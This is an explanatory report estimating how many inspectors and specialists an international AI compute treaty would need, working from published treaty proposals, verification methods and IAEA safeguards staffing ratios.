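# How many inspectors, and of what kinds, would an international AI compute treaty need?

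## What the inspectorate would check and how its staff are counted

An international AI compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the processing power, or "compute", used for artificial intelligence. The treaty might cap how much compute a developer may use to train one AI system, control the specialized chips that supply it, or both. An inspectorate would check compliance. Its staff would include inspectors with authority to enter sites and verify what a state has declared, as well as the analysts, engineers and support staff who plan the visits and interpret the results.

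No such inspectorate exists, and no published proposal appears to give a full staffing table for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty whose technical body has seven divisions, from chip tracking to legal compliance, but gives no headcount for any of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the likely number of inspections with the number carried out for nuclear treaties, but does not estimate how many people they would need. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) calls for a purpose-built inspectorate and leaves its staffing to future work. Any total therefore has to be calculated from a list of tasks, a count of sites and ratios taken from existing organisations.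 The obvious ones to use are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the body that prepares to verify the nuclear test ban (CTBTO).

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by the US Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*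 (2026). As reported, neither understanding limits compute or provides for inspectors.

### Why compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist of enormous numbers of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, has become the field's standard for comparing computing power. Any mixture of AI chips can be expressed in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same processing power.

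The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out the usual case for checking compute. Nobody can yet look inside an advanced model and reliably prove to another party how it works. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to monitor, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and frontier training takes so many of them that they fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. When the Board wrote, the compute used in frontier training had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits.

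People worry about what a model can do, and the amount of compute is a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. So most proposals that set limits use a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a run needs permission or is illegal. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²². Other proposals put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. European Union law already requires a model's provider to notify the EU's AI Office above a threshold of about 10²⁵, as the forum post *aml for ai as a verification mechanism* notes.

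Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by about threefold each year according to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a treaty that began by covering sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to cover sites of about 1,100 two years later to guard against the same capability, and sooner if algorithms improved faster. Inspectors would then have more sites to cover even if no new data centers were built. The draft treaty restricts algorithm research partly to prevent this.

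### Declarations and the three jobs

Inspection normally starts from a declaration, a state's own report of what it has and where. In nuclear nonproliferation, Baker writes, states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors check those reports. The AI counterpart is a register of chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to one another, and be updated at least every 90 days. A monitored site is a declared data center, chip store or chip plant that the inspectorate has the right to check. Koopmanschap and Barten, building on Scher and colleagues, divide the remaining work into three jobs: checking that monitored sites obey the rules, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding undeclared chips.

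**Checking known sites.** Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. The *Summary*, a plain-language account of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says this could start almost immediately with present technology. Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training models or running them, because most chips that run models can also train them. To check the workload, the operator logs what the chips computed, and inspectors choose some of that work and rerun it on hardware that both sides trust to see whether the results match. Power draw and network traffic provide a cruder test, since large training runs need heavy communication between chips. If doubt remains, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch the hardware off while inspectors or approved devices confirm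 that it stays off.

These checks can happen on a routine inspection, which follows a regular plan, or on a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Both leave gaps between visits. Physical inspection can be used now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it is labour-intensive and cannot watch a site continuously. A resident inspection fills the gaps by keeping inspectors at the site continuously or daily, but it needs many more inspectors.

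**Following new chips.** Inspectors would follow new chips from the plant that makes them, through packaging, testing and assembly, to the racks where they are installed. The work is mostly bookkeeping, with occasional travel. Chips that existed at the start, plus chips made since, minus chips destroyed under supervision, should equal the chips now at monitored sites, in transit or in permitted small holdings. A shortfall means that some chips have gone missing or that someone has misreported. Because there are few plants, the workload depends more on how many shipments inspectors must witness than on the number of plants. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of each transfer and let inspectors observe it.

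**Finding hidden sites.** Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker records that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. For AI, the search for undeclared sites begins with satellite images, electricity records, sales records and tips from insiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as a complement to other detection methods. Imagery works best on large sites. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and its cooling plant is unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

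Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much worse below 10,000, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Computing hardware can also be hidden inside a declared building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking data centers against their design plans for secret rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Searching for hidden sites, unlike checking known ones, has no set workload. An inspectorate could employ ten analysts on it or several hundred, depending on how many suspicious buildings there are and how much uncertainty the treaty's members will tolerate.

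### How to count the people

Figures for inspection bodies are easy to misread because total staff can be several times the number of inspectors. An inspector is a staff member authorized to enter sites and verify a state's declarations there. Total staff also includes analysts, laboratory and computer specialists, lawyers, translators, trainers and managers. A post is a budgeted position, whether or not anyone fills it. A full-time equivalent is one full-time employee's work for a year, so three people who each work full-time for four months count as one. A roster is a list of trained outside experts whom the inspectorate can call up for a mission but does not employ permanently.

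Inspection effort comes in person-days, one person working for one day. An IAEA publication that Baker quotes gives a sense of scale: checking the full inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. With all ten present throughout, that is 70 to 140 person-days for one inventory. To turn person-days into inspectors, one more number is necessary, the field days per inspector. These are the days a year that an inspector spends on inspection trips, after planning, training, report-writing and leave have taken their share. For visits, as opposed to continuous presence, the sum is:

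*inspectors = (sites × visits per site each year × inspectors per visit × days per visit) ÷ field days per inspector*

In an invented example, an inspectorate visits 60 sites twice a year and sends four inspectors for five days each time, which takes 2,400 person-days a year. It needs 30 inspectors if each spends 80 days a year in the field, but only 20 if each spends 120. The treaty and the data centers are the same in both cases, so the estimate of field days deserves as much care as the count of sites. If each inspector also needs three colleagues who do not inspect, an inspectorate with 30 inspectors has a total staff of 120.

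The formula assumes that work is spread evenly over the year, but some of it will be concentrated in short periods. There would be many registers to verify in a treaty's first months, and a challenge inspection can come at any time. An inspectorate can hire enough staff for its busiest periods and accept that some will be idle in other months, or it can hire for the average workload and call on its roster when it needs more people. A roster expert who serves ten days a year adds ten person-days without adding a permanent post, though someone still has to train that expert and keep their security clearance current.

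### Three example agreements

The size of the inspectorate depends heavily on what the treaty covers, so a single estimate would be misleading. This report uses three example agreements, which span the range of possible coverage, to make the arithmetic concrete. No government has proposed any of them in this form.

| Example | Members | What comes under inspection | Time for a site just below the limit to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
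|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Two states | Sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more (about 100 MW) | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Middle | Many states, under a multilateral treaty | Sites of 10,000 or more (about 10 MW) | 28 hours | 3 years |
| Broad | Nearly all states | Every cluster above 16, moved into monitored sites | 2 years | 2,000 years |

The last two columns scale up a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed and find that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Very large clusters may run less efficiently, so a cheat with thousands of chips could need longer than the columns show, but one who linked several uninspected sites would finish sooner.

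Even so, the times show which rules each example could support. The Narrow agreement could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴, because a site too small for inspection could break it in an afternoon. Even a ban at 10²⁷ would be unreliable. The Narrow agreement makes more sense as a deal between two rivals who want to watch each other's largest projects. The Middle agreement gives reasonable protection at 10²⁷ but little at 10²⁵, which an uninspected site could reach in about 12 days. Only the Broad agreement fits a limit as low as 10²⁴. Its 16-chip threshold comes from Scher and colleagues' draft. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would reach the threshold, but many companies and universities would.

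Membership also affects who the inspectors work for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that under bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases. The Narrow inspectorate might therefore be two national teams, each with its own managers and translators, while the Middle and Broad ones would more naturally be a single international organization.

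Under the Broad agreement, owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into monitored sites and use them remotely, so inspectors would eventually have far fewer places to visit than there are clusters today. But somebody would have to supervise the move, for which Scher and colleagues' draft allows 120 days. An inspectorate sized for the years afterwards would be much too small for those four months.

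## The tasks in published proposals and the specialists each one needs

The published proposals describe what inspectors would do in far more detail than how many there would be. Scher and colleagues give neither a headcount nor a budget. They say only that the members of their treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, would fund its technical body. A few numbers in their draft do affect staffing. Any one country could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and it would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. Inspectors should also be able to reach every monitored cluster from an international airport within about 12 hours.

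In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) grade dozens of verification methods by feasibility. A "medium" grade means that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. Putting many of the methods into practice would take "thousands of people", which they assume would be easy if governments cared enough. The 200 experts would work on a single method, and the thousands presumably include factory workers, data-center staff and officials who would never work for the treaty body, so neither figure estimates the size of an inspectorate. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the grades.

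The tasks in published proposals repeatedly require six kinds of specialist. Machine-learning engineers can read training code and tell whether a run is what its owner claims. Hardware-security engineers look for tampering in chips and in their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Data-center engineers understand power, cooling and networks. Cryptographers and other security engineers design ways for two distrustful parties to check each other without revealing secrets. Arms-control and intelligence analysts piece together the evidence about a country. Lawyers and negotiators settle what inspectors may see.

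### Work inside the data center

The first task is to count the chips. Inspectors pick a random sample of entries from the operator's register and check that each chip is in the rack where the register lists it. A modest sample will expose a large discrepancy, so they don't have to check every chip. A serial number on a label is weak evidence, because a state that wants to cheat can print labels. A better test is to have the chip answer a challenge using a secret key stored inside it, which a substitute would not have. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand attack by a state that had them in its own laboratory. A data-center technician can do most of the counting. A hardware-security engineer has to set up the key check but probably doesn't need to be on site for each inspection.

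The team also compares the building with its plans, looking for secret rooms. Hidden chips need electricity and cooling, so a data-center engineer would follow the cables and pipes as well as measure the walls. The electricity meter is a separate check. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts. If an operator declares 5,000 and the meter reads 9 megawatts, the unexplained power is enough to run another 2,500. The comparison gets much harder when a building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers, because somebody has to work out how much power each row of racks should draw.

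Before leaving, inspectors install equipment to monitor the site until the next visit. Scher and Thiergart expect them to bring their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's. An engineer has to place the cameras so that every rack is in view, close each housing with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it, and check the seals at the next visit. The footage should show whether anyone adds, removes or alters a chip. More cameras at the doors record what goes in and out.

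Other devices would monitor the chips' activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps, which record the data passing between chips so that software can compare it with the declared work, and analog sensors such as power meters. Security engineers from both sides would have to vet each tap design once, before either side let a tap near a valuable model. Network engineers working from a checklist can then install the taps at every site.

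Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about a simpler method, which is to limit the speed of network connections. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to everything outside. Training needs far more traffic between pods than answering users' questions in text does, so a slow connection would block training but still let the pods answer questions. In their worked example, the limit is 1 megabit per second in each direction. Loading one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to open a faster connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours.

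For this method, a network engineer traces the cables, confirms that the slow connection is the only way out of the pod, and searches for hidden transmitters. The visiting team doesn't need a machine-learning engineer, because nobody has to read the operator's code. But a few such engineers at headquarters would have to recalculate the limit whenever training methods changed. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and Scher and Thiergart already allow for a 10,000-fold reduction compared with the simplest method.

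If a broken seal or a gap in the footage suggests tampering, a hardware-security engineer compares the firmware with a reference copy, examines the casing and perhaps sends the chip to a laboratory. How often this is needed depends on how well the equipment shows tampering. Good seals can be checked quickly during an ordinary visit, but without them each doubtful chip needs a small investigation.

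### Checking what the chips computed

To re-run a workload, an inspector starts with the operator's log. For a training run, the log contains copies of the model saved at intervals, along with the training data, settings and random numbers used. The inspector picks two consecutive copies and loads the earlier one in a small data center that both sides trust. The inspector then repeats the training from there and compares the result with the later copy. If they match, that part of the run probably happened as declared.

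Software can repeat the runs, but people have to deal with results that don't match. Chips can produce slightly different results from identical instructions, so a machine-learning engineer has to decide whether a discrepancy is innocent. Operators could also cheat in ways that a simple comparison would miss. They could split a large illegal run into several legal ones, each continuing from the last, so Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors confirm that every declared run began from random values. Operators could also write code or data designed to fool the re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists reliable tests for this among the unsolved research problems.

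Inspectors then add up the computing time they have verified and work out what a cheat could do with the rest. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. If inspectors account for 95% of its computing time over a year, the missing 5% equals 438 hours of the whole site, enough to break a 10²⁴ FLOP limit fifteen times. They would have to account for about 99.7% to rule out even one violation. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, missing 5% each year would take 64 years to add up to a violation. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs far more checking of each site's work, even if the number of sites stays the same.

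Approving new training runs could take still more people. In Scher and colleagues' draft, no run above 10²² FLOP may start until on-site inspectors from both the United States and China have agreed in writing. The operator hands over all the training code and data, and the inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. This requires at least two machine-learning engineers at a time. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents can finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about 17 minutes, so one busy laboratory could submit many applications. If operators worldwide submitted 1,000 a year and each took two inspectors three days, the reviews would take 6,000 person-days, or the work of 30 engineers at 200 working days a year. These inputs are all assumptions, but the calculation shows that staffing could depend more on the number of applications than on the number of buildings.

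Scher and Thiergart suggest a way for inspectors to read less code. Engineers would get temporary access, confirm that the chips were running a permitted workload, and record the chips' power use and network traffic during that workload. Software would then check that later readings stayed close to the recorded ones. The engineers would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new type of workload or the readings differed too much. A data center that runs the same model all year might need only one review.

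But an inspector who has read a rival's code knows valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of making inspectors live on site and restricting their contact with home for a time, and they think the secrets might stay sensitive for months to a couple of years. If the restriction lasted six months, an engineer could cover at most two sites a year, even if each review took only a week. The restriction would also make the job unattractive to people AI companies want to hire.

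Under some treaties, inspectors would also examine the models themselves. The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues could test any model from a declared training run, partly to see whether the training limits were still low enough. Machine-learning engineers would run these tests. Scher and Thiergart describe filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. A multinational committee, cut off from outside networks, would examine whatever the filters flagged, and its workload would depend on how many false alarms they produced.

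### Following chips from the factory

Tracing new chips is mostly bookkeeping, so it suits analysts with auditing experience better than engineers. Inspectors would also visit chip plants to audit stocks, install cameras and interview employees. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues would also monitor memory makers and packaging and assembly plants, which would add to the number of sites.

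Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip and server makers, with international inspectors checking samples. They estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An analyst can't fully account for a country's chips when the starting count is that uncertain.

Someone also has to supervise the destruction of broken and retired chips and complete the certificates, because the draft counts each chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. This needs little expertise, and an inspectorate could reduce travel by letting sites store these chips for an annual visit.

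Checking a chip's design requires much rarer skills. If a treaty relies on security features inside the chip, inspectors must confirm that the factory built them and that nobody added a secret way around them. A hardware-security engineer would study the design and compare it with the physical layout of a few finished chips chosen at random. Scher and Thiergart imagine a small group of experts from each country doing this under strict secrecy. The work recurs with every new or revised design, but it doesn't grow with the number of chips the factory makes.

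### Interviews, evidence and disputes

Interviews require little new technology, so they could start early. Scher and Thiergart propose holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. An interviewer would probably need an interpreter and a machine-learning engineer who could notice when a technical answer made no sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that interviews work only if people who know about a violation cannot lie convincingly.

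The number of interviewers depends on who would be interviewed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If two people spent a day on each interview, including preparation and notes, interviewing all 5,000 researchers once a year would take 10,000 person-days, or 50 people working 200 days each. Interviewing all 70,000 conference attendees once a year would take 700 people. An inspectorate would very likely interview a sample and reserve longer interviews for people who had worked on something suspicious.

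Scher and colleagues would also place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. These auditors would enforce the draft treaty's limits on research, so a treaty that limited only compute could omit them.

All of this information goes to analysts, who judge whether a country is complying. An analyst might have a chip register that balances, a power reading that is slightly high, a satellite image of a new building and a tip from an employee with a grudge. Each could have an innocent explanation. The analyst has to work out which explanations fit all the evidence, request information that would distinguish between them and write an assessment that diplomats can defend. Knowing the country helps a lot, so it makes sense to divide the analysts by country.

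Scher and colleagues deliberately keep this part of their inspectorate small. Their technical body would receive intelligence from member states rather than collect its own, and the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort with access to all the body's information. This reduces the number of international posts, but national agencies would need staff to do the work, and the inspectorate's headcount would not include them.

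Lawyers and negotiators agree on the terms of access with each country. They also maintain the lists of acceptable inspectors, because in the draft both the accused country and its accuser must approve a challenge team. A country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, so the inspectorate would need at least one lawyer and one analyst on call at all times.

### Which specialist does which task

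No proposal assigns its tasks to professions. The assignments below are based on the skills each task requires, and some are debatable. For example, an inspectorate could train data-center engineers to do simple tampering checks.

| Task | Lead specialist | Who helps | What makes the work grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips and check their identities | Data-center engineer | Hardware-security engineer | Sites |
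| Compare buildings and power use with plans | Data-center engineer | Analyst with satellite images | Sites |
| Install and seal cameras, sensors and network taps | Data-center engineer | Security engineer | Sites |
| Test chips and casings for tampering | Hardware-security engineer | Data-center engineer | Sites and alarms |
| Review chip designs | Hardware-security engineer | Cryptographer | Chip designs |
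| Approve training runs, read code, re-run samples | Machine-learning engineer | Security engineer | Declared workloads |
| Trace chips from factory to rack | Analyst with auditing experience | Hardware-security engineer | Shipments and plants |
| Interview staff and handle tips | Arms-control analyst | Machine-learning engineer, interpreter, lawyer | People of interest |
| Search for hidden sites | Intelligence analyst | Data-center engineer | Suspicious buildings |
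| Weigh all the evidence on a country | Arms-control analyst | Machine-learning engineer, lawyer | States |
| Negotiate access and handle disputes | Lawyer or negotiator | Arms-control analyst | States |
| Design the devices and the secure methods | Cryptographer or security engineer | Hardware-security and machine-learning engineers | Almost nothing |

### What makes each role grow

Most roles have a core team that the inspectorate needs however small the treaty is, plus a part that grows with the workload:

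*people in a role = core team + (units of work × days per unit each year) ÷ working days per person*

The number of inspectors needed depends on the number of sites more in some roles than in others. Data-center engineers work site by site, so their number grows in proportion to the number of sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each site takes 40 person-days a year and an engineer can spend 100 days a year in the field. Then 50 sites need 20 engineers and 500 sites need 200. Suppose also that the inspectorate needs a core team of 40 cryptographers and security engineers however many sites there are, plus two more person-days of their work a year on each site's equipment. If each of them works 200 days a year, the inspectorate needs 40.5 of them for 50 sites and 45 for 500 sites, an increase of only 11%.

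The number of cryptographers needed is mostly fixed, however many sites the treaty covers, because they produce designs that others can copy. A method that can prove nobody has altered a log at one data center can do the same at 500. The strength of the opponent does affect the size of the team. Scher and Thiergart want methods that can withstand the most capable states, and they cite a RAND description of an attack by about 1,000 people over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The team has to prepare for that attack even if the treaty covers a single site.

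Distrust increases the number of experts needed, though. Neither the United States nor China would accept a device that only the other's engineers had examined, so each would need enough experts of its own to vet the shared design. An agreement between two hostile powers might therefore need nearly as many cryptographers as one with a hundred members, most of which would accept another member's review.

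The number of machine-learning engineers needed depends on how many workloads are declared, and especially on how many are of a new type. A low training limit adds to their work in two ways, because more runs need approval and inspectors have to account for more of each site's computing time. Hardware-security engineers work in two groups. The laboratory group grows with the number of chip designs, and the field group grows with the number of sites and alarms. Scher and colleagues name Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei, Cerebras and Groq as examples of AI chip makers. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The laboratory group therefore has a manageable number of designs to study, unless the treaty encourages more countries to develop their own.

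The number of analysts and lawyers needed grows mainly with the number of member states. Reading the declaration of a country with no large data centers would take less than one full-time person, while a country with hundreds may need a whole group. Scher and colleagues also propose that every member send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. If the treaty were as widely accepted as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, that division would have about 190 representatives in addition to its staff.

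The claim that the number of cryptographers stays fixed is hardest to defend for proposals that depend on special hardware. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small trusted processor next to each AI chip and encloses both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor can monitor the chip and block anything the treaty forbids. Engineers need to invent the device only once, but inspectors would need access to every existing chip to fit it. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in late 2024. If a server holds eight chips and a technician can convert five servers a day, each million chips would take 25,000 person-days, or 125 technicians for a year. This is a crude estimate, but the additional staff would be technicians rather than cryptographers.

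A related idea is the operating licence, which would let a chip run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renewed the licence. Software could issue millions of renewals, but for chips with no internet connection, somebody might have to deliver the licence on a physical drive, and that work would grow with the number of sites.

The claim fails in one case. Re-running sensitive workloads requires a data center that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart suggest staffing it with people who have little contact with the outside world. If one such center can serve the whole treaty, the number of security staff is fixed. But if every major power insists on keeping its secrets on its own soil, the inspectorate needs a separate security team for each center, and the number of security engineers would depend on a diplomatic decision.

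### Physical access now or special hardware later

The proposals agree on most of the tasks but disagree about how soon machines can do them. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on human inspectors. It requires continuous verification at monitored sites, and they expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips at first, because chip owners could probably bypass today's remote methods. The most sensitive work requires two sets of inspectors, since American and Chinese inspectors must both be present to approve a training run.

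*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives hardware a larger role. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide assurance by itself. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, network taps and analog sensors. The human layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. According to the paper, the human layers would probably be ready first, and the technical ones would remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas the draft treaty would monitor any cluster of more than 16 chips, so the same method would involve far fewer sites under the paper's scope.

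A treaty that ignored small clusters would need fewer data-center engineers, but Scher and Thiergart warn that this might change. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could one day train a model together almost as well as a single site with 100,000. Even if splitting the work cost 30% more, a government determined to cheat could afford it. They therefore trust tracking chips from the factory more than searching for secret buildings. That would shift some posts from satellite analysts to people who audit shipments.

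The technical methods would need many engineers before they could reduce the number of inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop a device that sits beside existing chips, and another year to manufacture and fit it. New chips with stronger security would take at least two years to develop, and replacing enough of the old ones would take more than a year after that. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for methods that could resist a state anxious not to get caught, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists 11 selected problems to solve across the three technical layers. If each took 200 experts a year, Scher and Thiergart's ceiling for a method of medium difficulty, the total would be 2,200 person-years, or 440 people for five years. Some of the problems are surely easier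 and others may be much harder. Many of the engineers would work for companies, universities or national laboratories, but the inspectorate would need enough of its own to judge the results.

Under Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering chips, staff go to the largest data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. By then the treaty's members should have identified every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Those above 1,000 follow by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. This seems to conflict with the text of their treaty, which allows 120 days for everything, but the two-year schedule seems more believable. Because most chips are in a small number of large sites, the early visits would cover most of the world's AI computing power but leave most clusters still to be inspected.

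For the first few years, then, the inspectorate would have to pay for both approaches at once. Data-center engineers would visit sites while other engineers developed equipment meant to replace many of those visits, and technicians would then have to install it. Staff numbers would probably peak during installation and fall only once both sides trusted the new devices enough to cut back on visits.

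## Staffing ratios from the IAEA's nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards is the closest existing model for an AI inspectorate that visits declared sites year after year. Safeguards are the agency's checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reports that the department had 848 staff and covered 1,367 nuclear sites in 2023. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) put the number of regularly deployed inspectors at about 275. Together, these figures give roughly five sites and three staff per inspector. Whether data centers would need similar ratios depends on what the other two-thirds of the staff do and how much attention each nuclear site gets.

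### Who does what in the department

Three operations divisions carry out inspections, each for its own group of states. Their staff also write a yearly evaluation of each state. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) describes the units that support these divisions. Information analysts compare states' reports with inspectors' measurements, satellite images and open sources. Instrument specialists prepare, test and repair cameras, seals and radiation detectors, and develop new ones. Laboratory staff in Seibersdorf, Austria, analyse samples of nuclear material and dust, with help from outside laboratories. An information technology group writes the department's software and protects its data. A smaller planning unit writes procedures, checks quality and trains staff.

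These units also work together to decide how often to visit each state. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure. A group of staff with the relevant expertise identifies each route by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, estimates how long it would take, and classes it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Short routes and sensitive materials, such as separated plutonium, get more frequent and more intensive checks. The group then chooses the visits and equipment that would detect each step, combining several checks in one visit where it can. A site therefore has no standard number of visits a year, and similar plants in different countries may get different amounts of inspection.

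### The workload since 2015

| Year | Sites | Visits | Field days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,286 | 2,118 (inspections only) | 13,248 |
| 2018 | 1,314 | 3,011 | 13,612 |
| 2023 | 1,367 | 3,136 | 14,302 |
| 2024 | over 1,380 | over 3,150 | – |
| 2025 | – | nearly 3,000 | – |

The 2015 figures come from an older IAEA publication, the 2018 figures from a fact sheet carried by the American Nuclear Society, and the 2024 figures from the IAEA's annual report. The newest figure, which covers 191 states, is from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Iran may partly explain the fall in 2025, since the agency could not verify material at several sites there, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The ratios below use 2023 because the figures for that year form a matching set.

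The jump in visits after 2015 is mostly due to a change in what the figure covers. The later rows count "in-field verifications", which include ordinary inspections, checks of a building against its design, and "complementary access", a visit to look for signs of undeclared work. Complementary access is the closest thing in routine safeguards to a challenge inspection, but it made up only 183 of the 3,011 verifications in 2018, or 6%, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

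Between 2018 and 2023, the numbers of sites and verifications each rose by 4% and field days rose by 5%, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 11%. Inspection work seems to depend more on the number of sites than on the amount of material. If the same held for AI, a data center that doubled its chips would not need twice as many inspectors. However, two years of data can't establish this relationship, and nuclear inspectors can leave much of the older material under seal.

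### The ratios and what they leave out

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sites per inspector | 1,367 ÷ 275 | 5.0 |
| Staff per inspector, including the inspector | 848 ÷ 275 | 3.1 |
| Verifications per site each year | 3,136 ÷ 1,367 | 2.3 |
| Verifications per inspector each year | 3,136 ÷ 275 | 11.4 |
| Field days per verification | 14,302 ÷ 3,136 | 4.6 |
| Field days per site each year | 14,302 ÷ 1,367 | 10.5 |
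| Field days per inspector each year | 14,302 ÷ 275 | 52 |

The inspector count is from 2022 and the other figures are from 2023. The Bulletin's 2022 figures, about 870 staff and just over 1,300 sites, put the first two ratios at 4.7 and 3.2, so mixing the two years makes little difference.

The definition of an inspector makes a bigger difference to the ratios. Some accounts give the IAEA about 350 inspectors. That figure may include everyone with authority to inspect, even managers and technical staff who seldom travel, though this explanation is a guess. The Bulletin's figure covers a core group that travels regularly. With 350 inspectors, the department would have 3.9 sites and 2.4 staff per inspector, and each inspector would spend only 41 days a year in the field. An estimate for AI should use the smaller group, because its purpose is to show how many people must be available to travel.

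The site count also includes many small locations. The 1,286 sites in 2015 comprised 709 nuclear facilities and 577 "locations outside facilities", such as university laboratories that keep small amounts of nuclear material. If facilities made up the same 55% of the total in 2023, there were about 750 of them, or 2.7 for each inspector. If the small locations took no inspection time, each facility would have received 19 field days a year instead of 10.5. They do take some time, so the true figure would be lower than 19. An AI treaty that covers only large data centers has no equivalent of these small locations, so its ratio should start nearer 2.7 sites per inspector than 5.0.

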